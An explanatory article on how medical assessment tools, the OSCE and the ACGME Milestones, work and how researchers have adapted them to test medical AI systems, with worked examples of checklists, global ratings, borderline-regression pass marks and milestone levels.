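# OSCEs and ACGME Milestones as Models for Grading Medical AI

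## Why would anyone examine a medical AI the way a doctor is examined?

The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) is a practical test in which medical students and doctors complete a series of timed clinical tasks, many of them consultations with actors playing patients. US residency programs track the progress of doctors in specialty training with the Milestones, a rating system from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits the programs. Since 2024, researchers have adapted both to judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems that talk with patients. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and reply in text or, increasingly, speech.

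For years, the usual way to test a medical AI model was to give it a written medical exam, because exam questions were easy to find and a computer can mark thousands of them in minutes. Medical schools had decided long before that written exams alone were a poor way to judge a doctor, and most of their reasons also apply to software.

### Miller's pyramid

Educators usually explain those reasons with a four-level pyramid that the physician George Miller proposed in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). At the bottom, a student *knows* facts, such as that a blocked coronary artery causes chest pain. At the second level she *knows how* to use them, so she can read a description of a patient with chest pain and work out what to do next. At the third level she *shows how* by interviewing someone who plays that patient while an examiner watches. The top level, *does*,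 covers what she does with real patients in her everyday work, when nobody is testing her. According to *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019), Miller complained that schools tested knowledge too much and behavior in a real consultation too little.

Written tests cover the lower two levels. Multiple-choice questions can test "knows how" as well as recall. Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010) note in *The assessment of professional competence* that certifying exams in the US and Canada did this by building their questions around short patient scenarios. The OSCE belongs at "shows how". Supervisors' ratings of doctors at work, which the Milestones draw on heavily, belong at "does", though the fit is slightly imperfect. Norcini (2003) points out in *Work based assessment* that observation only counts as "does" if it is routine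 or covert, since a doctor performing for a visiting observer is in something like an exam.

Tests higher in Miller's pyramid are not necessarily better. Norcini calls the superiority of workplace assessment a "sensible but still unproved assumption", and Miller held that no single method could capture medical practice. Educators have since suggested additions to the pyramid. *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) proposes one, and Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues (2021), in *Entrustment Decision Making*, propose another, based on decisions about how far to trust a trainee. In computer science, the survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) uses the original four levels as background for grading what medical language models can do.

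### The two frameworks in brief

Ronald Harden published the first OSCE in 1975 to address a problem with the older "long case" exam, in which a student's result could depend on one conversation with one patient. In an OSCE, each student sees many short cases, and every student sees the same ones. Standardized patients make this possible. They are people trained to portray the same case in the same way to every candidate, and AI papers often call them "patient actors". The method spread widely, and Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, call it the gold standard for assessing clinical competence.

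The Milestones grew out of six core competencies that the ACGME decided in 1999 every doctor should have: patient care, medical knowledge, professionalism, interpersonal and communication skills, practice-based learning and improvement (roughly, learning from one's own mistakes), and systems-based practice (working well within the wider health system). Residency programs struggled to turn this list into usable assessments, according to ACGME's own *Milestones Guidebook*. The Milestones, which date from 2013, break each competency into parts and describe five levels of development for each part. Every specialty has its own set because an internist and an interventional radiologist, for example, need different skills (UConn Health, *Residents/Fellows Policies and Procedures Manual*, 2025). A faculty committee reviews each trainee twice a year. The levels do not correspond to years of training,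 according to *Milestones 2.0*, from the Society of General Internal Medicine (SGIM). Programs should compare each resident with the written descriptions and never with other residents, according to *What Are the Milestones?*, from ACGME-I, the council's international arm.

### Where written exams run out

The best-known written test for medical AI is MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers four possible answers. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, gave all 1,273 test questions to a range of models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 96.86% correctly, missing 40. Scores can be even higher on specialist exams. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol missed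 one of 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's specialty-training exam. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (2026), García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues also found that the strongest models clustered near the maximum score.

When models answer almost every question correctly, a test can do little to rank them. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared fourteen models, and the top four all scored between 93.9% and 94.7% on MedQA, well within each other's margins of error. A model small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines scored 91.9%, compared with 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. That score is not a good reason to conclude that the small model is a better doctor than the experts.

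Models have not saturated every written benchmark. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model reached 83.8% against 90% for human experts. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the saturation as a property of the licensing-exam benchmark alone. They also found that when they deleted the answer options and had models write their own answers, the average score of twelve models across three question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with specialized medical training fell furthest. Part of the drop probably comes from some exam questions hardly making sense without their options. But 31 points is a lot to explain that way, which suggests that multiple-choice scores depend a good deal on seeing the options.

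Open-ended questions would restore some headroom. But van der Vleuten and colleagues, reviewing decades of research on human candidates, concluded that what a test measures depends much more on the task than on the form of the answer. For example, scores on elaborate written cases correlated strongly with scores on multiple-choice questions. This is compatible with the steep drop in AI scores, because a change of format can make a test far harder for everybody and still reward much the same ability. The candidate reads a finished case and responds to it with or without options, so examiners have to set a different task if they want to test something different.

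### What a consultation adds

The writer of an exam question has already done much of the doctor's job by choosing which symptoms to mention, including the relevant test results and providing enough information to reach an answer. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the information in their own benchmark's questions is sufficient, whereas a real patient's records may leave the matter open. In a consultation, the patient says "I've been feeling tired" and the doctor has to find out the rest.

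A doctor first has to choose what to ask. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 1,000 cases, each broken into small separate facts. In one condition, a model received all the facts at once and gave a diagnosis. In the other, it had up to 16 turns to question a simulated patient or order tests, and it learned only what it asked for. Across ten models, diagnostic success was about 20% lower on average when the models had to ask for the facts. Those models, including GPT-5, are now old, so the size of the drop may be a poor guide to how current ones would do.

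The more durable result is that the models' ranking changed. GPT-5-mini did better than DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 when it was given the complete case, but worse than both when it had to ask for the information. A hospital choosing among the three on written results would have picked the one that did worst when it had to ask questions. The GPT-5 models diagnosed well despite uncovering a comparatively small share of the relevant facts, while the older Qwen2.5 models uncovered a large share but diagnosed less well. Gathering information and reasoning from it are partly separate skills, and a written exam tests only the reasoning.

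A doctor also has to decide when to stop asking. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) created 200 situations from 50 synthetic cases by revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence in each. Three models each had to choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information and handing the case to a clinician. They disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, they disagreed in 37 of the 50 cases, and one of them, a Qwen model, asked for more information in half of those cases, when none existed. Those requests were more reasonable than they seem, because the models, like doctors, could not tell how much evidence was still hidden. The study is small and its cases are artificial, so it cannot establish which model had the best policy. It does show that models given the same facts can behave very differently, which an exam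 that requires an answer every time would not reveal.

Doctors also have to advise patients, whether after a diagnosis or instead of one. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated visit in which a pregnant woman wants advice about her diet. GPT-5.5 took an excellent history and converted her vague account of her meals into estimated quantities. But it then gave her only vague cautions, never told her how much fish the guidelines recommend, and left her last two questions unanswered. It met two of the seven criteria for communication. A multiple-choice question about fish in pregnancy could have tested whether the model knew the guideline, but not whether the patient would go home knowing it.

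### Reliability and validity

If consultations make a better test, someone has to score them. Debates about the quality of such scores keep returning to two terms, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a student called Ana interviews a standardized patient with chest pain and scores 80%.

*Reliability* is how consistent the score would be with another case, another grader or on another day. If a second examiner watches the same interview and gives Ana 55%, or if Ana does well with a chest pain patient but badly with a headache patient the next morning, then her 80% depended a good deal on luck. Variation between cases is harder to fix than disagreement between examiners. According to Van der Vleuten and colleagues, one of the best-documented findings in the field is that performance on one case is a poor guide to performance on the next.

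*Validity* is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Suppose the school fixes the first problem by having Ana interview twenty different patients, and the average settles at 80% regardless of who grades. Those twenty observed interviews are good evidence for letting Ana interview patients on the ward with a supervisor nearby. If a hospital used the same score to let Ana manage chest pain alone at night, the evidence would be thin, because nobody has seen Ana read a heart tracing or choose a drug. The same score is therefore valid for the first use but not the second.

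Whether the OSCE is valid therefore depends on what its results are used for, and so does any claim that a medical AI has passed a valid exam. García-Hidalgo and colleagues argue that evidence that a written test works for selecting human doctors does not automatically support the same interpretation of a model's score. Their argument also applies to other kinds of exam, including the OSCE.

### Two ways of borrowing

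Researchers have adapted medicine's practical exams for AI in two ways. In the first, an AI system consults with human standardized patients, usually alongside doctors who see the same cases, and clinicians grade the results. The main examples are the trials of AMIE, a research system from Google. In the latest, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), professional actors played 100 scenarios over video calls.

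The other way replaces the people with software. An *AI patient* is a language model that plays the patient from a script, and an *AI grader* is a language model that scores the consultation against written criteria. Liang and colleagues built their test this way, using teaching cases that medical educators had written for standardized patients. They sorted the scoring criteria under the ACGME's six core competencies. This is a fairly light use of the ACGME framework, since each criterion is either met or missed and the test doesn't use the five levels of the Milestones.

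Automation makes large-scale testing practical. Liang and colleagues put seven models through 1,638 cases each, which no group of actors could manage at a reasonable cost. Developers can also rerun an automated test every time they change a system, and Nagda and colleagues used AI patients and an AI grader while building AMIE, before they brought in the actors. But automation makes a low score harder to interpret. The AI under test may have failed to ask about a symptom, the AI patient may have failed to mention it when asked, or the AI grader may have missed the exchange. Human actors and examiners make such mistakes too. To find out how often the software makes them, clinicians have to read the transcripts, which brings back some of the labor the software was supposed to save.

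## How does an OSCE turn a consultation into a score?

Before the OSCE, medical schools tested clinical skill by sending a student to one patient, or a few, and having two examiners question her. Ronald Harden and three colleagues in Dundee and Glasgow thought this left too much to luck, since one student might get an easier patient and a more generous examiner than the next. Examiners also did not normally watch the student interview the patient, so the exam could end up testing factual knowledge instead of clinical skill. *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* (Newble, 2004) describes a similar problem in North America, where the National Board of Medical Examiners dropped its oral clinical exam after finding that its examiners' marks correlated poorly with one another.

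In the exam that Harden's group introduced in 1975, students rotated through 16 stations on a hospital ward, spending five minutes at each. At the first station of each pair, the student performed a task, such as listening to a heart or taking a history from a breathless patient. At the second, she answered multiple-choice questions about what she had found and could not return to the first. At some stations, an examiner watched her and ticked "yes" or "no" for each action on a checklist, such as timing the pulse with a watch. The group later added partial credit and a five-point rating of general proficiency, so the early OSCE already used both checklists and overall ratings, the two scoring methods that researchers have argued about since.

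Harden's group gave the new exam to 33 students and the old one to 66 classmates in two groups. Marks on the new exam correlated at 0.63 with marks on a written exam, while the correlations for the old exam were 0.17 and 0.21. Part of the 0.63 probably reflects the similarity between two written tests, because half of the new exam's stations were question stations. The old exam's low correlations suggest that its marks were mostly noise, since what a student knows should have some effect on how she handles a patient.

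According to Newble, the "objective" in OSCE referred to giving every student the same task and scoring them all against the same criteria. The word slightly overstates the exam's objectivity, because people still have to choose the tasks and write the criteria.

### Building the stations

An OSCE starts with a blueprint, a grid with skills along one side and clinical problems along the other. Newble uses chest pain as an example. A school could test different skills on this problem by asking students to take a history from a patient with angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart), interpret a heart tracing, demonstrate resuscitation or teach a patient about medication. The organizers pick squares from across the grid so that the exam samples the whole range of what students should be able to do. A sample blueprint in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*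 (Khan, Gaunt and colleagues, 2013) has ten stations that cover four topics and three kinds of skill.

People choose the problems on the grid according to their opinion of what matters. In *Assessing the validity of an OSCE*, Dizon, Malcolm and colleagues (2021) wanted to test Canadian endocrinology residents on conditions so rare or urgent that the residents might never see them in training. They surveyed 13 program directors and 29 recent graduates, half of whom replied, then used a second survey to rank the conditions and cut the list to five, including thyroid storm, a life-threatening surge of thyroid hormone. Only 14 people answered the second survey, so a fairly small group settled the content of the exam.

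Next, someone writes each station: the candidate's instructions, the patient's script and the marking sheet. In one of Harden's scripts, the patient is a 23-year-old nurse who has had asthma since childhood and smokes 10 to 15 cigarettes a day. She became breathless suddenly, and an injection from her family doctor did not help. She has no cough and no chest pain. These absent symptoms matter as much as the other details, because an actor who improvises a cough for one student gives that student a different case. Khan and colleagues recommend that other examiners review each new station and that the school then pilot it. The school can do this by including the station in a real exam without counting its score. Students know that the exam includes such a station, but not which one.

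Standardized patients need training too. For the final exam at Mexico's national university, Trejo-Mejía and colleagues trained 124 of them in a workshop and then tested them in a practice OSCE eight months before the real one. All of them had already worked in at least five OSCEs, but the organizers still dropped two for poor performance. Newble, summarizing the research, reports that well-trained standardized patients are indistinguishable from real ones and stay consistent over time. According to Wood (2011), standardized patients also do the scoring in some OSCEs, while others use an examiner, often a physician.

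Finally, examiners have to learn what earns a mark. At the Mexican exam, they studied the stations and scoring forms beforehand, and nobody examined a student they knew. The University of Leeds uses about 500 examiners for its final-year OSCE, most of them clinicians taking a few hours away from their patients, so its instructions have to be very specific. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) gives an example in which a student who measures blood pressure to within 5% of the right value gets full credit, one within 10% gets partial credit, and anyone further off gets none. The form shows letters instead of points so that examiners cannot see how much each item is worth.

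### One consultation, two scores

A *checklist* is a list of specific actions, each marked done or not done. A *global rating* is the examiner's overall judgement on a short scale, and it can differ widely from the checklist score.

In an invented eight-minute station, two students, Maya and Ben, each see Mr. Hall, 58, who has had tightness in his chest on the stairs for a month. If the student lets him talk, he adds that it woke him twice this week. That should worry a doctor, because angina that starts to occur at rest can be a sign that a heart attack is coming. The examiner fills in a ten-item checklist for each student and then gives a global rating, where 1 is a clear fail, 2 borderline, 3 a pass, 4 a good pass and 5 excellent.

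| | Maya | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Asks where the pain is | Yes | Yes |
| Asks what it feels like | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether it spreads | Yes | Yes |
| Asks what brings it on | Yes | Yes |
| Asks what relieves it | No | Yes |
| Asks about sweating, nausea and breathlessness | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about smoking | No | Yes |
| Asks about heart disease in the family | No | Yes |
| Asks about current medicines | No | Yes |
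| Explains what should happen next | Yes | No |
| **Checklist score** | **60%** | **90%** |
| **Global rating** | **4** | **2** |

Ben has memorized a good list of questions and works through it. When Mr. Hall mentions waking up at night, Ben says "okay" and asks about smoking. When Maya hears the same thing, she follows up, learns that the attacks are becoming more frequent, and tells Mr. Hall that he needs to go to the hospital today. She runs out of time for her other questions. A stricter examiner might well mark her down for forgetting to ask about his medicines, but few examiners would prefer Ben's consultation.

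A better checklist would include the night-time pain, but checklists tend to leave out items like this. Items that are easy to define get onto the form, while equally important ones that are harder to define stay off it, a problem Newble calls "trivialization." Agreement among experts does not necessarily help. Chumley (2008), in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, argues that experts vary so much in what they would ask a given patient that the list ends up with the items nobody disputes, such as when the symptoms started. Students can earn many of those marks without knowing any medicine. Newble adds that students who have seen the form may practice for it.

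Global ratings have the opposite weakness, because they depend on what the examiner notices and values. An examiner may give too much credit for a confident manner, for example. Schools try to limit this with behavioural anchors, which describe the conduct that earns each point on the scale. *Measuring the quality of an objective structured clinical examination* (Cade and Mueller, 2023) includes a scale for a test of balance and coordination. It runs from a student who skips some of the tests, gives instructions nobody could follow or does something dangerous, to one who performs every test perfectly and gives instructions a layperson would understand.

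### Do checklists penalize experts?

If Maya's trouble is typical, checklist scores might stop rising, or even fall, as doctors get better. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family doctors, each of whom interviewed two standardized patients for 15 minutes. The practicing doctors earned higher global ratings than the trainees but lower checklist scores.

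The usual explanation, which Chumley gives, is that experts reach a decision in fewer steps and so leave items on the list undone. Chumley also describes two students who both ask a headache patient about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, while the other asks every patient the same questions, whatever the complaint. They get the same marks, though an experienced doctor watching would see that the first is reasoning and the second may not be.

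The direct evidence for the shortcut explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests, though the explanation is plausible. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) classified every utterance in videotapes of interviews with the same design. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the experienced doctors said, and the rest included empathy, information and summaries. The difference is in the expected direction but not huge. Of the patterns examined over the course of the interview, only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, so whatever the examiners were rewarding in the experts was hard to count.

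The other classic study, *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (Regehr, MacRae and colleagues, 1998), tested 53 surgical residents, in their first to sixth years, at eight stations where they performed parts of operations on models. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global rating, and another gave only a global rating. The study measured how far residents who did well at one station also did well at the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this consistency was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the stand-alone global ratings. Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in residents' years of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%.

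Global ratings did better than checklists, and filling in a checklist first did not improve the ratings. But checklist scores still accounted for 58% of the variation in training, so they clearly reflected expertise. This result is much less unfavorable to checklists than the one from the psychiatric interviews. The raters were also surgeons judging surgery, and a school with less expert examiners cannot assume that their overall impressions would be as good.

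Later results are mixed. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 residents, global ratings correlated with a knowledge test at 0.27 and checklist scores at 0.14. Both correlations are weak. Only the first was statistically significant, but with this many residents the difference between them could easily be chance. In a heart ultrasound study, *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, both methods separated 45 physicians by level of expertise. The researchers suspected their checklist did well because it scored each item on a five-point scale.

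Wood and Pugh (2019) challenge Hodges and colleagues most directly, pointing out that a widely repeated doctrine rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They scored internal medicine residents in their first four years with both checklists and global-style ratings, at 27 stations over three sittings. At only one station, the ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13, the two rose equally. This is good evidence that the doctrine is too broad, but it doesn't quite refute the original finding. The doctors who did badly on checklists in 1999 had finished training, and shortcuts may take longer than four years of residency to develop.

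That suggests a checklist is reasonable for a beginner, who ought to be thorough, and riskier for someone with enough experience to know what to skip. Checklists also suit tasks with one correct sequence. Even Chumley, who would abandon or at least rethink them for consultations, considers them ideal for inserting an intravenous line. They can also give more useful feedback, since a student can learn more from "you did not ask about medicines" than from "2 out of 5". The University of Edinburgh (2024) advises its station writers that detailed mark sheets give more reproducible results when the markers are not experts in the subject. Newble prefers to combine a checklist for content that a student must cover with a global rating for matters such as how well she explains things.

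### Better checklists

Homer and colleagues argue that OSCEs no longer fit the assumption behind much of this debate, that every item is worth one point and is either done or not done. A typical Leeds station has about 13 items. Some are "key features", the things that matter most in that case, and others combine several small actions into one larger judgement, such as whether the student prescribed safely. The items also carry different weights. A student might get 0 points for failing to do something, 1 for doing it and 4 for doing it well. On a form like that, Maya could have earned several points for pursuing the night-time pain. Liang and colleagues scored AI consultations on criteria that were each either met or missed, which is closer to the older kind of checklist.

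Homer and colleagues rescored a real final-year exam without the weights to see whether they mattered. The pass rate hardly moved, from 88.9% to 89.7%. But eight students, 3% of the year, got a different result, which determined whether they had to sit another 12 stations. Under the unweighted scoring, five would not have had to sit those stations and three others would. The researchers estimate that the eight made up about 30% of borderline students, assuming that a tenth of the class was borderline. The weighted scores also agreed somewhat better with the examiners' global ratings, which favors weighting but does not establish that the eight weighted results were correct.

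### Where the pass mark comes from

Most methods of *standard setting*, or choosing a pass mark, try to estimate what a barely competent student would score on a particular station. A fixed mark such as 50% ignores how hard the station is. Failing the bottom tenth of each class makes little sense for a test of competence, because a student's rank depends on the rest of the class and an unsafe student could pass in a weak year.

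In the Angoff method, judges set the pass mark before the exam. They imagine a borderline student and estimate her chance of getting each item. For Mr. Hall's station, they might say 95% for asking where the pain is and 40% for asking about heart disease in the family. If their estimates for the ten items average 56%, the pass mark is 56%. Judges may disagree about what a borderline student can do, which makes these estimates difficult.

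Borderline methods set the pass mark using real students instead of the imaginary student. Examiners give each candidate a global rating as well as a checklist score. In the simplest version, the *borderline group* method, the pass mark is the average checklist score of the students whose global rating was borderline. Newble reports that this method gives similar results to Angoff, takes less time and is easier for examiners.

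*Borderline regression* uses every student's results. Suppose ten students, including Maya and Ben, see Mr. Hall, and two of them receive each global rating.

| Global rating | Checklist scores |
|---|---|
| 1 (clear fail) | 30%, 40% |
| 2 (borderline) | 40%, 90% (Ben) |
| 3 (pass) | 60%, 70% |
| 4 (good pass) | 60% (Maya), 90% |
| 5 (excellent) | 90%, 90% |

Plot each student as a point, with the global rating along the bottom and the checklist score up the side, and draw the straight line that fits the points best. For these ten students, the line is:

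checklist score = 30 + 12 × global rating

Each extra point of global rating goes with 12 more percentage points on the checklist. The pass mark is the predicted checklist score at the borderline rating of 2, which is 30 + 12 × 2 = 54%. Seven students pass and three fail.

Under the borderline group method, the pass mark would have been 65%, the average of 40% and 90%, and Maya would have failed with 60%. Ben's odd result strongly affects the pass mark when he is one of two borderline students, but much less when he is one of ten. The main attraction of regression is that it reduces the effect of a single odd result, especially in small classes.

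Ben passes comfortably either way, even though the examiner thought he was borderline. The global ratings set the pass mark, and each student's checklist score determines whether that student passes. The examiner's judgement therefore still matters, even though the exam seems to rely on checklists alone. For instance, a generous examiner will lower the pass mark because she rates weaker performances as borderline.

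The scale does not need a point called "borderline". Dizon and colleagues used a six-point scale and read the pass mark off at 3.5, the midpoint. With very few candidates, the calculated pass mark can be higher than anybody's score. This happened at their station on an overactive thyroid in pregnancy, where the pass mark was 7.4 out of 10 and only ten residents took the exam.

Cade and Mueller suggest two checks before trusting the result. The candidates should be spread fairly evenly over the rating scale, and the line should account for at least half of the variation in checklist scores. For the ten students who saw Mr. Hall, it accounts for 57%, but it would account for 92% without Maya and Ben. A low figure can therefore be a sign that the checklist scores and the examiner's ratings depend on different things.

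The choice of method can greatly change the results. Cade and Mueller applied borderline regression to seven stations taken by 24 chiropractic students and got pass marks between 59% and 68%, compared with the school's traditional 50%. At one station, a third of the class would have failed under the new pass mark, though nobody had failed under the old one. But that station had no clear failures to anchor the lower end of the regression line, so Cade and Mueller recommend using a previously established pass mark in such cases.

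To combine the stations, schools usually add up the station pass marks and compare the total with the student's total score, so a good station can make up for a bad one. In the exam that Dizon and colleagues ran, the overall pass mark was 59.2%. One endocrinology resident scored 60% and would have passed, despite falling short at three of the five stations. Some schools therefore also require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations.

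## How do the ACGME Milestones describe growing competence?

An OSCE shows how a student handled a set of simulated patients on one day. A residency program observes a trainee treating real patients for years and needs to record whether she is improving.

### From six competencies to Milestones 2.0

The six core competencies of 1999 defined what a doctor should be good at, but not how a good first-year resident differs from a good third-year one. In 2001, the ACGME launched the Outcome Project to judge residency training by its results, but the competencies remained difficult to assess. In response, the ACGME added the Milestones and the committees that assign them.

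ACGME's current rules, the *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), define each competency in detail. The table below shortens those definitions. In the examples, Maya, the student from the chest pain station, is now a first-year resident, and Mr. Hall is a real patient on her ward.

| Competency | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | Gives appropriate, effective and compassionate treatment | Recognizes that his angina is getting worse and orders the right tests |
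| Medical knowledge | Knows the science and applies it to the patient | Can explain why chest pain at rest is more worrying than chest pain on the stairs |
| Interpersonal and communication skills | Exchanges information well with patients, families and colleagues | Explains the plan to Mr. Hall and his wife and checks that they understood it |
| Professionalism | Acts ethically and puts patients' needs before her own interests | Tells her supervisor promptly that she forgot to order a blood test |
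| Practice-based learning and improvement | Examines her own work and improves it | Notices that she often forgets to ask about medicines and changes her routine |
| Systems-based practice | Works well within the wider health system | Gives the night team a clear handover and finds out whether he can afford his new pills |

An examiner could judge some of these from a single consultation, such as whether Maya explained the plan clearly. But she would have to see Maya again, perhaps weeks later, to know whether the new routine had worked.

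Each specialty divides the competencies into *subcompetencies*, such as history taking. *Milestones Report 2023* (Edgar, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) lists 21 subcompetencies in internal medicine and 27 in neurology, 12 of which concern patient care.

Working groups of specialty board representatives, program directors, residents and others wrote the original scales. Several groups started at the same time, and according to ACGME's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), the council let their scales differ to win the specialties' support. For example, some groups called the graduation target "Level 4", while others called it "Ready for Unsupervised Practice".

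Milestones 2.0, the revised version, made the wording clearer and more uniform across specialties. The push for uniformity was strongest in professionalism, communication, practice-based learning and systems-based practice, where the specialties have most in common. Internal medicine switched in July 2021. By the end of the 2022–2023 academic year, every specialty and subspecialty had switched except 15 pediatric subspecialties.

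The revision also changed how internal medicine rates beginners. On the old scale, a committee could record a "critical deficiency" in any subcompetency. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Internal Medicine Residency Assessments*, Boatright, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied 9,026 residents from the graduating classes of 2016 and 2017. A third of them received at least one critical deficiency in their first year. A rate that high suggests that committees were applying the label to ordinary beginners, though some residents may have deserved it. Catalanotti, Lo and Bates explain that a new resident can be at Level 1 of the new scale without being "critically deficient".

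In September 2026, the ACGME proposed further rule changes that would take effect in July 2028. The draft of ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) keeps the six competencies, the Milestones and the committees, but adds AI to two of the competencies. Programs would have to teach and assess the ethical use of AI under professionalism and its use in patient care under systems-based practice. The draft treats AI as a tool for residents rather than as a candidate to be assessed.

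### One skill at five levels

The transitional year is a year of general clinical training that some doctors complete before starting a specialty such as radiology. The table below paraphrases the history-taking scale in ACGME's *Transitional Year Milestones* (2019). The examples with Mr. Hall are invented, but the call to the pharmacy follows a suggestion in ACGME's *Transitional Year Supplemental Guide* (2019), which gives examples for each level.

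| Level | What the resident does | What Maya might do with Mr. Hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtains an accurate history | Records correctly that he has had tightness on the stairs for a month and that it woke him twice this week |
| 2 | Also organizes and reports the history, and looks for information from other sources | Presents his story in a sensible order and learns from his pharmacy that he stopped collecting his blood pressure pills |
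| 3 | Consistently takes a comprehensive history and makes use of patterns in past data | Reads his old records, as she does with every patient, and sees that his cholesterol has been rising for five years |
| 4 | Consistently gives a concise, focused history with subtle details that support a diagnosis | Asks whether fewer stairs now bring on the pain, and begins her report with the attacks at night |
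| 5 | Consistently serves as a role model and teacher of focused history taking | Teaches a student why "it woke me twice" should change the rest of the interview |

Each description is a behavioural anchor, like those schools write for the points on a global rating scale. As the levels rise, the anchors describe different kinds of behaviour, not just more of the same.

From Level 1 to Level 3, the resident takes a broader history, adding other sources and then past data. At Level 4, the history narrows from "comprehensive" to "focused". A resident who moves from Level 3 to Level 4 may therefore ask fewer questions, and experienced doctors can lose marks on an OSCE checklist for doing the same. In theory, she can still take a comprehensive history, because a resident at any level should also have mastered the levels below it, but she knows when a patient doesn't need one.

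The word "consistently" first appears at Level 3. Maya could take an excellent history from Mr. Hall and still not be at Level 3, because we can't tell from one history how well she usually does.

Other scales put much more weight on independence than this one, which hardly mentions it. In ACGME's *Internal Medicine Supplemental Guide*, a Level 1 resident takes a history "with guidance". On the transitional-year scale for clinical management, which covers ordering tests and starting treatment, residents at Levels 1 and 2 work under direct supervision and those at Level 3 work under indirect supervision.

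On other scales, the situations get harder as the levels rise. In ACGME-I's *Transitional Year Milestones* (2023), a Level 2 resident builds a good relationship with patients in straightforward encounters, and a Level 3 resident does so in challenging ones. A resident who has had only straightforward encounters has had no chance to show Level 3, however good she is with people.

Level 5 of the history-taking scale concerns teaching, so a resident who takes better histories than anyone else in the hospital but never teaches would stay at Level 4. UConn Health (2026) labels the five levels novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert, and describes Level 5 as aspirational.

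### What the wording leaves open

None of the anchors gives a number, so it is unclear whether Maya takes comprehensive histories "consistently" if eight out of ten are comprehensive. The supplemental guide's example for Level 3 describes a resident who "regularly" identifies patterns, which is also vague. "Subtle" is hard to judge too, because a detail that seems subtle to a new supervisor may be obvious to a cardiologist.

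The guide's examples can add to the confusion. At Level 2 of the clinical management scale, the resident works under direct supervision, but the guide's example is a resident who writes orders for a patient with chest pain while her supervisor is available only by phone. That sounds like indirect supervision, which the ACGME's draft rules define as having a supervisor immediately available but not watching or listening. Committees might place the same resident at different levels depending on whether they followed the scale or the example.

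The guide warns that its examples are not requirements, and it encourages each program to write its own version, with local examples, so that its faculty share an understanding of the levels. This should help the members of one committee agree with each other, but it may not help two hospitals agree and could make their ratings harder to compare. Edgar and colleagues list differences in interpretation as one possible reason that ratings vary, especially outside patient care and medical knowledge.

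The Milestones rely on people who know a resident's work to decide whether a description fits her. Defining "consistently" more exactly, say as nine histories out of ten with a list of what each must contain, would turn the scale into a checklist, and checklists tend to favor whatever is easy to count.

### How a resident gets a level

No single supervisor assigns the levels. Residents move between departments in blocks called rotations, and faculty must observe them on each one and write an evaluation at the end. On rotations longer than three months, faculty must write an evaluation at least every three months. The program must also use other evaluators, who may include fellow residents, patients, other staff and the resident herself.

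For history taking, the ACGME's guide suggests several kinds of evidence, including direct observation, reviews of patient records, feedback from colleagues, OSCEs, and standardized patients. A program can therefore use the two frameworks together, with an OSCE result as one piece of evidence for a milestone level.

The evidence goes to the program's Clinical Competency Committee, which must include at least three faculty members and can also include other health professionals who work closely with the residents. At least twice a year, the committee reviews all the evaluations and decides which level best fits each resident in each subcompetency. The ACGME describes the result as a "synthetic judgment of progress" and says it did not design the Milestones tables as evaluation forms for individual rotations. A supervisor who has worked with Maya for four weeks should report what she saw and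 leave the committee to judge Maya's level from all the reports.

Suppose the committee discusses Maya in December. Four supervisors have praised her histories as accurate and well organized, and a nurse mentions that she always calls the family when a patient is confused. Two supervisors say she uses old records well. A third says she skips them on busy nights, and a review of her notes supports this. The committee decides she has shown everything at Level 2 and part of Level 3, so it marks the box between them.

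The forms have a box between each pair of neighboring levels, which a committee marks when a resident has substantially shown the lower level and some of the higher one. The five levels and the four boxes between them make a nine-point scale. The transitional-year form also has options for residents who have not completed Level 1 and for residents the committee cannot yet assess.

The committee advises the program director, who has the final say. The director, or someone acting for her, then goes through the results with Maya and helps her make a plan, perhaps to find a faster way of checking old records at night. UConn Health recommends that residents also rate themselves twice a year and compare their ratings with the committee's. If Maya had given herself a 4, the difference would be worth discussing.

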